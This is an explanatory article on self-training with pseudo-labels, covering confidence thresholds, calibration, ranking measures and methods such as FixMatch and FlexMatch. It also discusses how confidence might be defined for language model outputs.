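# Selecting Pseudo-Labels by Confidence, and Why Confidence Is Hard to Define for Language Model Outputs

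## Labels, models and the self-training loop

In self-training, a machine learning model labels unlabelled data and then learns from its own labels. Researchers have studied the method since the 1960s, first with classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, and more recently with language models. In most versions, the model learns only from the labels it is most confident in, so the method needs a numerical measure of confidence. Language models don't automatically provide one for the text they write, as classifiers do for the classes they assign.

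### Labelled and unlabelled data

A label is the answer that belongs to an example, such as "cat" for a photograph or "spam" for an email. Labelled data are examples paired with their labels, and unlabelled data are examples alone. In supervised learning, a model uses labelled data to learn a mapping from examples to labels (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006, *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*). If the labels come from a finite list, the task is classification and the model is a classifier. A gold label is one that counts as correct because a person, a reference answer or a reliable check supplied it.

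A typical neural network classifier returns more than the name of a class. It first computes a raw score for every class on the list (a "logit"), and a function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(class i) = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

A classifier might assign a photograph probabilities of 0.97 for cat, 0.02 for fox and 0.01 for dog. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the usual measure of its confidence. Confidence may not match accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 97% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.97 are correct.

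Labels cost money and time, especially when only an expert can supply them, as *SimPLE* (2021), a paper on classifying images with few labels, points out. *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) used 37,232 examples of ambiguous English words, each labelled by hand with one of two meanings. The labelling had taken three years. Raw text was plentiful, and Yarowsky's collection of news, abstracts, transcripts and novels ran to 460 million words. Semi-supervised learning methods combine a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Self-training is one of these methods.

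### The loop

Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the field, set out the procedure. In its basic form it goes like this:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
2. Run the classifier on the unlabelled data, and note the most probable class for each example along with its probability.
3. Select the examples on which the classifier is most confident, for instance those whose probability reaches a threshold.
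4. Take the selected examples out of the unlabelled pool and add them to the training data, each with its predicted class as its label.
5. Train a new classifier on the enlarged set and return to step 2. Stop when the pool is empty or when nothing left in it passes the selection.

The labels that enter in step 4 are pseudo-labels. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) describes them in much the same way, as model outputs that training then uses like any other label. The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, has three parts in the version that Amini and colleagues give:

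loss = average error on gold labels + γ × average error on pseudo-labels + λ × a penalty on complicated classifiers

The number γ sets how much weight the pseudo-labels get as a group. The formula does not distinguish correct pseudo-labels from wrong ones, so any protection against wrong ones has to come from step 3.

Sometimes a model can't learn anything from its own output. Amini and colleagues note that if a classifier pseudo-labels the whole pool at once, the classifier trained on the result performs exactly like the first one. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien give a more precise version, in which the unlabelled data have no effect if the loss only counts mistakes. A classifier always agrees with its own predictions, so its pseudo-labels contain no mistakes for it to correct.

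Common loss functions depend on the classifier's probabilities, not just on how many examples it gets wrong. The standard one, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to an example's label. A photograph with the pseudo-label "cat" and a probability of 0.80 therefore still has a loss of 0.22, and training pushes the probability towards 1. This also changes the probabilities for similar photographs, including some that looked like nothing in the labelled set. If similar photographs mostly belong to the same class, the classifier gets better. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien call this condition the cluster assumption (points in one cluster tend to share a class), and they warn that adding unlabelled data can make predictions worse when the data carry no useful information about the classes.

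### Three early versions

Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien trace self-training to the 1960s and call it probably the oldest idea for using unlabelled data in classification. In *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, Scudder (1965) analysed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern, first with a teacher and then with its own output in the teacher's place. Without a teacher, the machine never converges to the best possible detector, but Scudder found that it performs almost as well in any practical case.

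Yarowsky used the self-training loop to tell apart the meanings of words such as "plant", which can be a living thing or a factory. Out of 7,538 uses of "plant", 82 occurred with the word "life" and 106 with "manufacturing", and Yarowsky took those 188 as the starting labels. A classifier trained on them learned further clues, for example that "animal" nearby points to the living thing and "equipment" to the factory. Yarowsky then used it to label the other 7,350 uses, kept the labels whose probability exceeded a threshold, retrained the classifier, and repeated these steps. By the end, "growth", "car" and "union" ranked above the two starting words in its list of clues. Across twelve ambiguous words, the method reached 95.5% accuracy when a person quickly chose the starting clues, compared with 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-made labels.

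Unlike the basic loop, Yarowsky's kept a pseudo-label in the training set only while its probability stayed above the threshold. If later evidence pushed the probability below the threshold, the example went back into the pool and could later receive the other label. Yarowsky reports that this typically corrected early mistakes, though a strong misleading clue could still become entrenched.

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) brought the method to deep neural networks. It labelled every unlabelled image with its most probable class, with no confidence threshold, and recomputed these labels at every update of the network. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this cut the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03% when only 600 images had gold labels. With 3,000 gold labels the gain was smaller, from 3.72% to 2.80%.

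Lee's network skips step 3, which seems to conflict with the warning about labelling everything at once, but two features of its design help explain why it still worked. The weight on the pseudo-labels starts at zero and rises slowly, so the network's earliest guesses, which are its poorest, have no effect on training. The loss also rewards extreme probabilities, which under the cluster assumption moves the boundary between classes into regions with few examples. Later image classifiers went back to using a threshold, often a strict one.

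### How a language model writes

A language model is also a kind of classifier. Its input is the text so far, and its classes are all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four tokens. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more.

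To produce text, the program running the model picks one token, appends it to the input, and runs the model again on the longer input. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time, and the text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" would follow the opening above in about 44 of 100 runs. Two runs on the same prompt can then diverge at any token, after which each continues from its own text. One complete output drawn this way is called a sample, or in many papers a rollout.

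A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The program divides every raw score by the temperature before it applies softmax. For the same four tokens, Jurafsky and Martin work out the results:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

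The four raw scores are the same in every row. The probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.95 only because whoever runs the model chose a different temperature; the model itself has not changed. Anyone who treats such a probability as confidence therefore needs to state the temperature and justify the choice.

For some tasks, a language model gives a clear probability for its answer. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the prompt ends "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:". Comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token lets the language model act as a two-class classifier.

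In most uses, current models write out their reasoning before they give an answer. This practice began as a prompting technique called "chain of thought", and developers now train models to do it. Consider a school problem from the data that Jurafsky and Martin use as an illustration: Herman feeds the birds half a cup of seed every morning and another half every afternoon through December, January and February, so how much does he need? The solution adds 31, 31 and 28 to get 90 days, then multiplies by one cup a day to get 90 cups. Another sample might multiply half a cup by 180 feedings and also get 90. A third might read just as smoothly but give February 29 days and get 91. The text leading to the final answer can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, while the answer itself takes up only one or two.

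### Two ways to train on selected outputs

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. Some authors, including Jurafsky and Martin, also call this self-training because nobody has to add labels. It differs from the loop above because the right answer in pretraining is the token that comes next in the text, whereas the loop uses answers the model generated.

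Pseudo-labels can enter afterwards by two routes. The first is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of prompts with responses. Training makes every token of a response more probable given the tokens before it. Normally people write or check the responses. In self-training, the model generates samples for prompts that have no gold label, some rule selects among them, and the model trains on the selected samples as though a person had supplied them. The five steps carry over almost unchanged. But the model learns to imitate the whole response, so if a selected sample reaches the right answer through muddled reasoning, the model is trained on that reasoning too.

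The second route is reinforcement learning. Each output gets a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs with a high reward. In an example from the RLHF Book lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A program extracts the final answer from the output, and the reward is 1 if that answer equals 77. The wording and length of the reasoning don't affect the reward. Jurafsky and Martin describe this as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It depends on a gold label, here 77, or some other reliable check.

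When the correct answer is unknown, a pseudo-label can take its place. The model generates answers to the question, a procedure selects one of them as probably correct, and outputs that match it receive the reward. Another option is to use a confidence score directly as the reward, without a pseudo-label.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning respond differently to a wrong pseudo-label. In fine-tuning, a sample that fails the selection drops out and has no further influence. Reinforcement learning, in its usual forms, makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. If the pseudo-label for the prime problem is 75, samples that end in 75 become more likely, and samples that end in the correct answer, 77, become less likely.

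Like step 3, both routes need a way to tell which outputs are probably right without a gold label. An image classifier returns one answer with one number attached, such as "cat, 0.97", so a programmer can sort a million photographs by that number. A language model given the birdseed problem returns a paragraph that ends in "90 cups". If the paragraph is 150 tokens long, the run also produces 150 probabilities. Each is the probability of one token given the text before it, and none is the probability that Herman needs 90 cups. It is therefore unclear which number, from that run or from some further procedure, should serve as the confidence score for the answer.

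## Selecting pseudo-labels by confidence

For an image classifier, the usual rule is to keep each pseudo-label whose score reaches a fixed threshold, such as 0.95. The main alternative is to rank the pseudo-labels by score and keep a fixed share of them, such as the top 40%. A threshold keeps more labels as the model becomes more confident, whereas ranking keeps the same share regardless of confidence. Amini and colleagues describe a version of ranking that increases the share each round until it covers half of the unlabelled data. This version adds the easiest examples first, an order researchers call a curriculum.

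### Purity against coverage

Purity is the share of selected pseudo-labels that are correct, and coverage is the share of unlabelled examples that are selected. A stricter confidence threshold usually raises purity and lowers coverage.

Suppose a calibrated classifier labels 1,000 photographs, 400 with a score of 0.98, 300 with 0.85 and 300 with 0.60. Because the scores are calibrated, the expected number of errors is 8 in the first group (2% of 400), 45 in the second (15% of 300) and 120 in the third (40% of 300).

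| Threshold | Labels kept | Expected errors | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 98.0% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 53 | 92.4% | 70% |
| none | 1,000 | 173 | 82.7% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 adds 255 correct labels and 45 wrong ones. Removing it adds another 180 correct labels and 120 wrong ones. Which row is best depends on how much damage a wrong label does. If one wrong label cancels the benefit of three correct ones, lowering the threshold to 0.80 helps, because the 45 wrong labels cancel only 135 of the 255 correct ones. Removing the threshold does not help, because the 120 wrong labels cancel the benefit of 360 correct ones and only 180 are added. Nobody knows this ratio in advance, and using it assumes that all correct labels are equally useful, which is doubtful.

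In practice nobody knows the purity either, since the unlabelled examples have no gold labels. Amini and colleagues describe one workaround, which is to calculate an upper bound on the share of wrong labels among those kept and choose the threshold that minimizes it. They also caution against very high thresholds. The scores may be biased because they come from a model that has seen few gold labels, and the best threshold can change between rounds.

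### The loss with a threshold

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, a paper from Google on image classification, write the loss for plain pseudo-labelling with a threshold in a form equivalent to this:

loss on unlabelled data = (1/N) × sum over N examples of [1 if max(q) ≥ τ, otherwise 0] × (−log q(ŷ))

- N is the number of unlabelled examples in a batch, the small group of examples that the program processes at each update.
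- q is the list of class probabilities that the model gives for one example, and max(q) is the largest of them.
- τ is the threshold.
- The square bracket is a switch. It equals 1 for an example that reaches the threshold and 0 for one that doesn't.
- ŷ is the most probable class, which serves as the pseudo-label, and −log q(ŷ) is the cross-entropy.

A photograph with a top probability of 0.97 adds 0.03 to the sum. One with a top probability of 0.60 would add 0.51, but the switch sets that to zero.

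The formula divides by the size of the whole batch, including the examples that fail the threshold. Early in training few examples pass, so the unlabelled data have little influence, and their influence grows as the model becomes more confident. Lee's network needed a hand-made schedule to get the same effect. Sohn and colleagues found their network didn't need one, and they suggest the threshold is the reason.

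### The argument for selection

The case for training on the labels that pass rests on four premises:

1. More confident predictions are more often right.
2. The remaining errors do not push training in a common direction.
3. The selected examples teach the model something it does not already do.
4. The link between confidence and correctness survives training.

The case fails if any one of the four assumptions is false. A score that doesn't rise with correctness selects labels no better than random choice. Eight errors among 400 labels matter little if they are scattered, and more if all eight are foxes labelled as cats. If training makes the model more confident about everything, right or wrong, the threshold eventually stops filtering anything out.

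Even with 100% purity and a score that never degrades, training could still be pointless, because the selected examples might only repeat what the model already does. There is good reason to suspect this, since selection by confidence keeps the examples with the least to correct. With a threshold of 0.95, no selected example has a loss above about 0.05. An example pushes up the raw score of its pseudo-label with a strength of 1 minus that label's current probability, so an example at 0.60 would push eight times as hard as one at 0.95.

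The problem is clearer with soft labels, which keep the model's probabilities for every class instead of just the top class. *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2026) points out that a model already fits its own soft labels perfectly. Unless the loss includes another term, such as a penalty on large weights, the old model is a solution to the new training problem, and if it is the only solution, nothing changes. Any improvement has to come from information outside the label.

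### Altered inputs

*FixMatch* gets that information by altering the images. The program makes two copies of each unlabelled image. It changes one weakly, with a small shift and, half the time, a mirror flip. It distorts the other strongly, with random changes to properties such as colour, contrast and rotation, and then blanks out a patch. The classifier predicts a class for the weakly altered copy. If the probability of that class reaches 0.95, it becomes the pseudo-label for the strongly altered copy, and the classifier trains on the pair. Only the last term of the formula above changes, with q(ŷ) becoming the probability of ŷ given the distorted image.

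The model might assign "cat" a probability of 0.97 on the weakly distorted copy of an image, but only 0.40 on a copy that is tilted, tinted green and half hidden. The loss is then 0.92 instead of 0.03, so the model can still learn a lot from the second copy. The extra information comes from the people who chose the distortions, because they know that a tilted green cat is still a cat. Training on the distorted copies teaches the model this without anyone having to label another image.

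Sohn and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With 250 gold labels, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.07%, compared with 49.78% for plain pseudo-labelling with the same network. Part of that gap comes from the strong distortions. A network trained with them on just the 250 labelled images, without pseudo-labels, had an error rate of 39% to 42%, depending on the kind of distortion. The pseudo-labels account for the rest of the drop, from about 40% to 5%.

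Another experiment by Sohn and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the distortions. When they trained on weakly altered images instead of strongly altered ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing, so filtering by confidence was not enough to make training work. The images used to produce the labels also had to be altered, but only weakly. When they were strongly distorted too, training broke down early, and when they were not altered at all, the network overfitted its own predictions.

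FixMatch no longer holds the accuracy record. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* lists it at 95.74% accuracy and the best later method at 96.88%. FixMatch also depends on knowing which changes to an input preserve its label, and these differ between kinds of data. For text classification, Sohn and colleagues mention back-translation, which means translating a passage into another language and back.

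### Nearby examples and shared features

Alterations also link different images to each other, and a correct label can spread along the links. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turn this into a theorem. They call two examples neighbours if some altered version of one nearly coincides with some altered version of the other. They then assume two things about the data:

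- **Expansion.** Take any sufficiently small group of examples from one class. The group and its neighbours together must be at least c times as large as the group alone, or fill the whole class. In other words, a class has no isolated pockets.
- **Separation.** Examples from different classes are almost never neighbours.

Suppose a classifier has labelled some cats as foxes. Because of expansion, these cats have many neighbours outside their group, and most of those are correctly labelled cats. A new classifier trained to fit the pseudo-labels while giving neighbours the same class can't match both the wrong labels and the correct ones next to them. Since the correct ones are more numerous, it fits the pseudo-labels best by calling all of these animals cats.

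The theorem puts a limit on the new classifier's error:

new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × error of the pseudo-labels + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Here μ is the small share of examples for which an alteration can change the true class. The pseudo-labels must be wrong for less than a third of the examples in every class, and c must be greater than 3 so that the first factor is below 1. If c is 6 and μ is zero, pseudo-labels with a 10% error rate produce a classifier with an error rate of at most 4%.

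This answers the worry that a model can't learn from its own output, provided that the data do expand. Wei and colleagues present evidence from generated images that they do. They had to use a generator because the images in a real training set lie too far apart to be neighbours, so the assumption concerns all the images that could occur, not just those collected. The theorem doesn't directly support selection by confidence, though, because it has no threshold and the new classifier trains on every pseudo-label.

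An example that the model labels confidently can also contain clues it has not yet learned to use. Yarowsky's classifier learned clues such as "animal" and "equipment" from such examples. Co-training, a relative of self-training, deliberately uses this by training two classifiers on different parts of each example and having each learn from the other's pseudo-labels. Wei and colleagues give the example of web pages, where one classifier uses the words on the page and the other uses the links pointing to it. If the words make a page's topic obvious but its links are of a kind the second classifier has never seen, the second classifier can learn a good deal from the first's label, though the first learns nothing new from it.

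### Choosing the threshold

Sohn and colleagues also trained FixMatch with eight thresholds, using the same 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images. The coverage and purity below were measured at the end of training.

| Threshold | Coverage | Purity | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.00% | 93.61% | 6.40% |
| 0.50 | 100.00% | 94.60% | 5.87% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 94.65% | 5.09% |
| 0.85 | 99.31% | 95.68% | 5.12% |
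| 0.90 | 99.21% | 96.15% | 4.90% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 96.53% | 4.84% |
| 0.97 | 96.35% | 97.70% | 5.00% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 97.94% | 5.05% |

Purity rises with the threshold throughout the table, but the test error stops falling at 0.95. Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. The evidence for this is fairly weak. From 0.75 upwards, the error rates differ by less than 0.3 percentage points, which is less than the typical variation between sets of 250 labels. Even the strictest threshold kept 92% of the images by the end, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where a high threshold discards most of the data. The model may also be overconfident, since about 2% of the labels in the last row were wrong, whereas calibrated scores of 0.99 and above would give an error rate of at most 1%.

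Lucas, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2022), in *Barely-Supervised Learning*, tested FixMatch on STL-10, a harder dataset of larger and more varied photographs. Some of its 100,000 unlabelled images belong to none of its ten classes. With only 40 gold labels, FixMatch reached 35.8% accuracy at a threshold of 0.95, 33.9% at 0.98 and 28.4% at 0.995. Results varied by around five points between runs, so the difference between the two lower thresholds may be noise, but the strictest one does look worse. At that threshold, more of the pseudo-labels were correct, but too few images received one.

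Lucas and colleagues describe this as a dilemma. The threshold has to be high enough to stop errors from spreading and low enough to give the network something to train on, and on some data no value may do both. When no class reaches the threshold for an image, their method still uses the image by training the network to put two altered copies of it in the same cluster, which requires no class labels. Accuracy with 40 labels then rose to 61.8% at a threshold of 0.95, 64.2% at 0.98 and 64.1% at 0.995. The stricter thresholds no longer lowered accuracy, which supports the idea that a shortage of training signal had caused the earlier drop.

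### Confirmation bias

Once a wrong label gets past the threshold, training makes the same mistake more likely. Say a classifier calls a fox a cat with a probability of 0.96. The loss pushes this probability towards 1, so the fox passes again in the next round, and similar foxes start to pass too. After a few updates, the first fox would pass even a threshold of 0.99. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this confirmation bias, where the network overfits to its own incorrect predictions and becomes harder to correct.

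Arazo and colleagues tried to weaken the effect of each pseudo-label instead of filtering them. Their network trained on soft pseudo-labels for all the unlabelled images. They added mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog is labelled 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Training on blends makes a network's predictions less extreme. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 gold labels, mixup cut the error rate from 11.40% to 7.16%. With 500 gold labels, the error rate with mixup was still 32.10%. A batch of 100 images then contained only about one with a gold label, so Arazo and colleagues also set a minimum number of labelled images per batch, so that every batch included some correct labels.

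The initial labels matter for the same reason. Sohn and colleagues ran FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with one labelled image per class. Median accuracy was 78% when those images were typical of their classes, but with the most unusual images, training failed and accuracy stayed at 10%.

Part of the trouble is that the same model predicts the labels and supplies the scores used to select them, so a misleading feature in the training data can corrupt both the labels and the scores. *In all Likelihoods* (Rodemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) argues that selection is a separate decision from prediction and need not use the same model. It proposes judging each candidate pseudo-label by how well it fits under several different models. In the paper's experiments, making selection less dependent on one choice of model sometimes improved accuracy substantially.

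### Classes that are hard to learn

A single threshold for all classes favours the easy ones. Suppose that most of the 400 photographs with a score of 0.98 in the example above are cats, and most of the 300 with a score of 0.60 are foxes. A threshold of 0.95 then produces a training set with 98% purity but hardly any foxes. The next classifier trains mostly on cats and gives foxes even lower scores, so fewer of them pass the threshold.

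The usual remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class, as *FlexMatch* (2021) does in extending FixMatch. Ideally, each class's threshold would be the general threshold multiplied by the model's current accuracy on that class, so that poorly learned classes get lower thresholds. Measuring that accuracy would require gold labels, so FlexMatch estimates it by counting the unlabelled examples the model confidently assigns to each class and dividing each count by the largest. If the model confidently labels 1,000 examples as cats and 500 as foxes, the simplest version of the rule keeps the threshold for cats at 0.95 and halves the one for foxes to 0.475. As the model improves on foxes, their threshold rises back towards 0.95.

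To balance the classes, the method accepts less certain labels for the hard ones, even though more of those labels will be wrong. According to *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, it also assumes that all classes are equally common and that a class with few confident examples is difficult. If foxes have few confident examples only because they are rare, the lower threshold lets in animals that aren't foxes.

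Lucas and colleagues avoid the first assumption by using the labelled data to estimate how common each class is. Their method slightly raises a class's threshold whenever the class receives more than its expected share of pseudo-labels, and lowers it when the class receives less. On STL-10 with 40 labels, this added an average of 2.6 percentage points to the gain from their clustering task.

Sohn and colleagues found a larger effect when they adjusted the probabilities instead of the threshold. They rescaled the predictions so that each class came up about as often as in the labelled data. On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, this cut the error rate from 49.95% to 40.14%. Balancing the classes seems to matter much less when labels are plentiful. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* reports that FlexMatch reached 95.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, 0.07 points more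 than FixMatch.

### Few rounds and many

In image experiments, the threshold, the distortions and the network all affect the result, so it is hard to tell when selection helps. Takahashi analyses a case simple enough to calculate. The data form two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, one cloud per class, and a linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The classifier is first trained on labelled data, then receives a fresh batch of unlabelled points each round. It labels them, drops those too close to the boundary, and fits a new boundary to the rest, with a penalty on large weights. For each total number of rounds, Takahashi looks for the settings that give the lowest final error.

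Selection helps a lot when there are few rounds. The best strategy is to keep the confident points, give them labels that are close to all-or-nothing, and change the classifier substantially at each round. Selection helps most when the first classifier is poor and the batches are large, because there are many wrong labels to avoid and enough points remain after selection.

With many rounds, selection hardly matters, and the best strategy is to use soft labels and a weak penalty so that each round changes the classifier only slightly. Takahashi attributes this to small steps accumulating information almost without noise. If the penalty has strength λ, each round moves the boundary in a useful direction by an amount proportional to λ, while the random error it adds has variance proportional to λ². Halving λ doubles the number of rounds needed to cover the same distance but quarters the variance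 each round adds, so the total variance is halved. When the two classes are equally common, the final classifier is nearly as good as one trained on the same amount of data with true labels.

Takahashi derived these results with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but they agree well with simulations. The analysis uses fresh data at each round, which makes it easier for errors to average out. Practical self-training usually reuses the same pool of unlabelled examples, so the results may not carry over directly. The batches must also be large enough relative to the number of dimensions, or performance becomes very poor.

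Unequal class sizes cause trouble here too, even with only two classes. Over many rounds the boundary still turns towards the right direction, but it ends up in the wrong place. The penalty shrinks the weights, which set the boundary's direction, but not the constant term, which shifts it towards one class or the other, so the constant gradually becomes too large relative to the weights. Takahashi corrects this by fixing the constant at its initial value and moving gradually from soft labels to hard ones. With both changes, self-training comes close to training with true labels even when one class makes up only 20% of the data.

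## What selection needs from a confidence score

The argument for selection assumes that more confident predictions are more often right. This could mean that labels scored 0.98 are right 98% of the time, or only that they are right more often than labels scored 0.85. Some selection rules depend on the score's value and others only on how it ranks the labels, and a score can have either property without the other.

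### Calibration

A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value s,

P(correct | score = s) = s

This is the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give for a classifier's top class. It makes purity predictable. Take all the labels that score at least t. Among those that score exactly s, a share s is correct. The purity of the whole selection is the average of these shares, weighted by how many labels have each score, so

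purity above t = average score of the selected labels ≥ t

The inequality holds because every selected label scores at least t. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, a threshold of 0.80 keeps 400 labels scored 0.98 and 300 scored 0.85. Their average score is 0.924, which matches the purity of 92.4% in the table. A calibrated score is useful here because it lets us calculate purity without gold labels.

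Now suppose the 400 labels with an average score of 0.98 are right only 88% of the time. Then 48 of them are wrong, not 8. The strict threshold also becomes much less useful, because lowering it to 0.80 adds 300 labels that are right 85% of the time and reduces purity only from 88% to 86.7%. Anyone who trusted the scores would expect purity to fall by 5.6 points instead of 1.3, and might reject the extra labels even though they are worth adding.

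Nobody can check calibration at every value of s, because hardly any two predictions have exactly the same score. The usual workaround is to sort predictions into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compare accuracy with the average score in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average score in the bin|

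In the example, the bin with the 400 overconfident labels has a gap of 0.10 and the other two bins have none, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. The ECE is low even though all of the error falls on the labels that a threshold of 0.95 would keep. A high ECE can also come mostly from low-scoring labels that selection discards.

Selecting labels with a fixed threshold mainly requires scores to be calibrated near that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95. If labels scored 0.99 are right 97% of the time, the scores are slightly too high, but the labels are still accurate enough to keep. A larger error at the threshold does affect selection, because labels scored 0.95 would be kept even if only 80% of them were right.

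### Ranking ability

The usual measure of ranking ability is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct labels that pass the threshold against the share of wrong labels that pass, as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

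Suppose three correct labels score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a correct label with a wrong one. The correct label scores higher in five of them, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Taking the top 10% of labels requires only ranking ability. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores preserves their order, so the top 10% stays the same, but it can ruin the calibration. Taking the fourth root of every score in the photograph example turns 0.98, 0.85 and 0.60 into 0.995, 0.96 and 0.88. The table compares the original calibrated scores with this version and with two extreme cases. In all four, 827 of the 1,000 labels are correct.

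| Score | ECE | AUROC | Labels kept at a threshold of 0.95 | Purity of the top 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.98, 0.85 or 0.60 | 0 | 0.79 | 400, of which 98.0% correct | 98.0% |
| Fourth root of the original | 0.12 | 0.79 | 700, of which 92.4% correct | 98.0% |
| 0.827 for every label | 0 | 0.50 | none | 82.7% |
| 0.02 if correct, 0.01 if wrong | 0.81 | 1.00 | none | 100% |

If every label gets the average accuracy as its score, the scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for selection. Any threshold keeps either all the labels or none, and choosing the top 40% requires breaking ties at random. The score in the last row makes no sense as a probability, but it separates correct labels from wrong ones perfectly.

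AUROC measures ranking across all pairs of correct and wrong labels, including pairs near the bottom of the list, whereas the purity of the top 10% depends only on the labels at the top. A good ranking also doesn't provide an estimate of purity, so the top 10% of a poor model's labels could still be mostly wrong. If a score ranks labels well but is badly calibrated, enough gold labels make it possible to find a threshold that gives the desired purity, but self-training rarely has many to spare.

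### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling as a simple repair for miscalibrated classifiers. It divides the raw scores by a temperature T, as in text generation, but uses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled examples. A T above 1 makes the classifier less confident. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

Temperature scaling also preserves the order of the examples when there are two classes, but it can change the order when there are three or more. Suppose a classifier gives one photograph 0.90 for cat, 0.10 for fox and practically nothing for dog. It gives another 0.91 for cat and 0.045 each for fox and dog, so the second photograph ranks higher. At a temperature of 2, the first photograph's score falls to 0.75 and the second's to 0.69, so the first now ranks higher. A higher temperature raises small probabilities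 relative to large ones, and this lowers the second photograph's score more because it has two rival classes with appreciable probability instead of one. Temperature scaling can therefore change which labels make the top 10%, which may improve or worsen the selection.

### Overconfident networks

Guo and colleagues measured calibration on image and document classification, mostly with neural network designs current at the time. The ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53%. Temperature scaling cut the ECE to 2.02% for the five-layer network and 1.26% for the 110-layer network.

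Training with cross-entropy may explain why networks become overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further mainly by raising the probabilities it assigns to the correct labels. Late in one CIFAR-100 run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the cross-entropy on the same images got worse as the network's confidence became a poorer estimate of its accuracy.

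These results are from 2017 and may not apply to every later design. *Do not trust what you trust* (Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that vision transformers, a newer type of image network, are better calibrated than the convolutional networks that Guo and colleagues mostly tested. The repair is hard to use when labels are scarce. Guo and colleagues set aside 5,000 labelled images to choose T on CIFAR-100, whereas many of the FixMatch experiments had only 250 gold labels in total.

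When a model is overconfident, the labels above a threshold can be wrong much more often than their scores suggest, even if more confident labels are still more likely to be right.

### Information that the top probability lacks

Rizve, Duarte and colleagues (2021) measured purity in *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling*. They trained a network on 1,000 gold labels from CIFAR-10 and used it to label the other training images, about 49,000 of them. Without selection, 72.03% of the pseudo-labels were correct. Keeping only those with a probability of at least 0.7 raised this to 77.44%, so the premise held, but selecting by confidence improved purity only a little.

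Rizve and colleagues then added a measure of uncertainty. They ran each image through the network ten times, switching off a random part of the network each time (a technique called dropout), and calculated the standard deviation of the class probability across runs. They kept a label only if its probability was at least 0.7 and its standard deviation was at most 0.05. This left 20,217 labels, and 94.87% of them were correct. Part of the improvement may come from keeping fewer labels.

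The error rates after training suggest what the extra measure contributed:

| Pseudo-labels used | Error with 1,000 gold labels | Error with 4,000 gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.66% | 16.65% |
| All | 22.60% | 12.94% |
| Confident ones | 16.50% | 10.02% |
| Confident ones, with dropout used to improve calibration | 13.68% | 8.09% |
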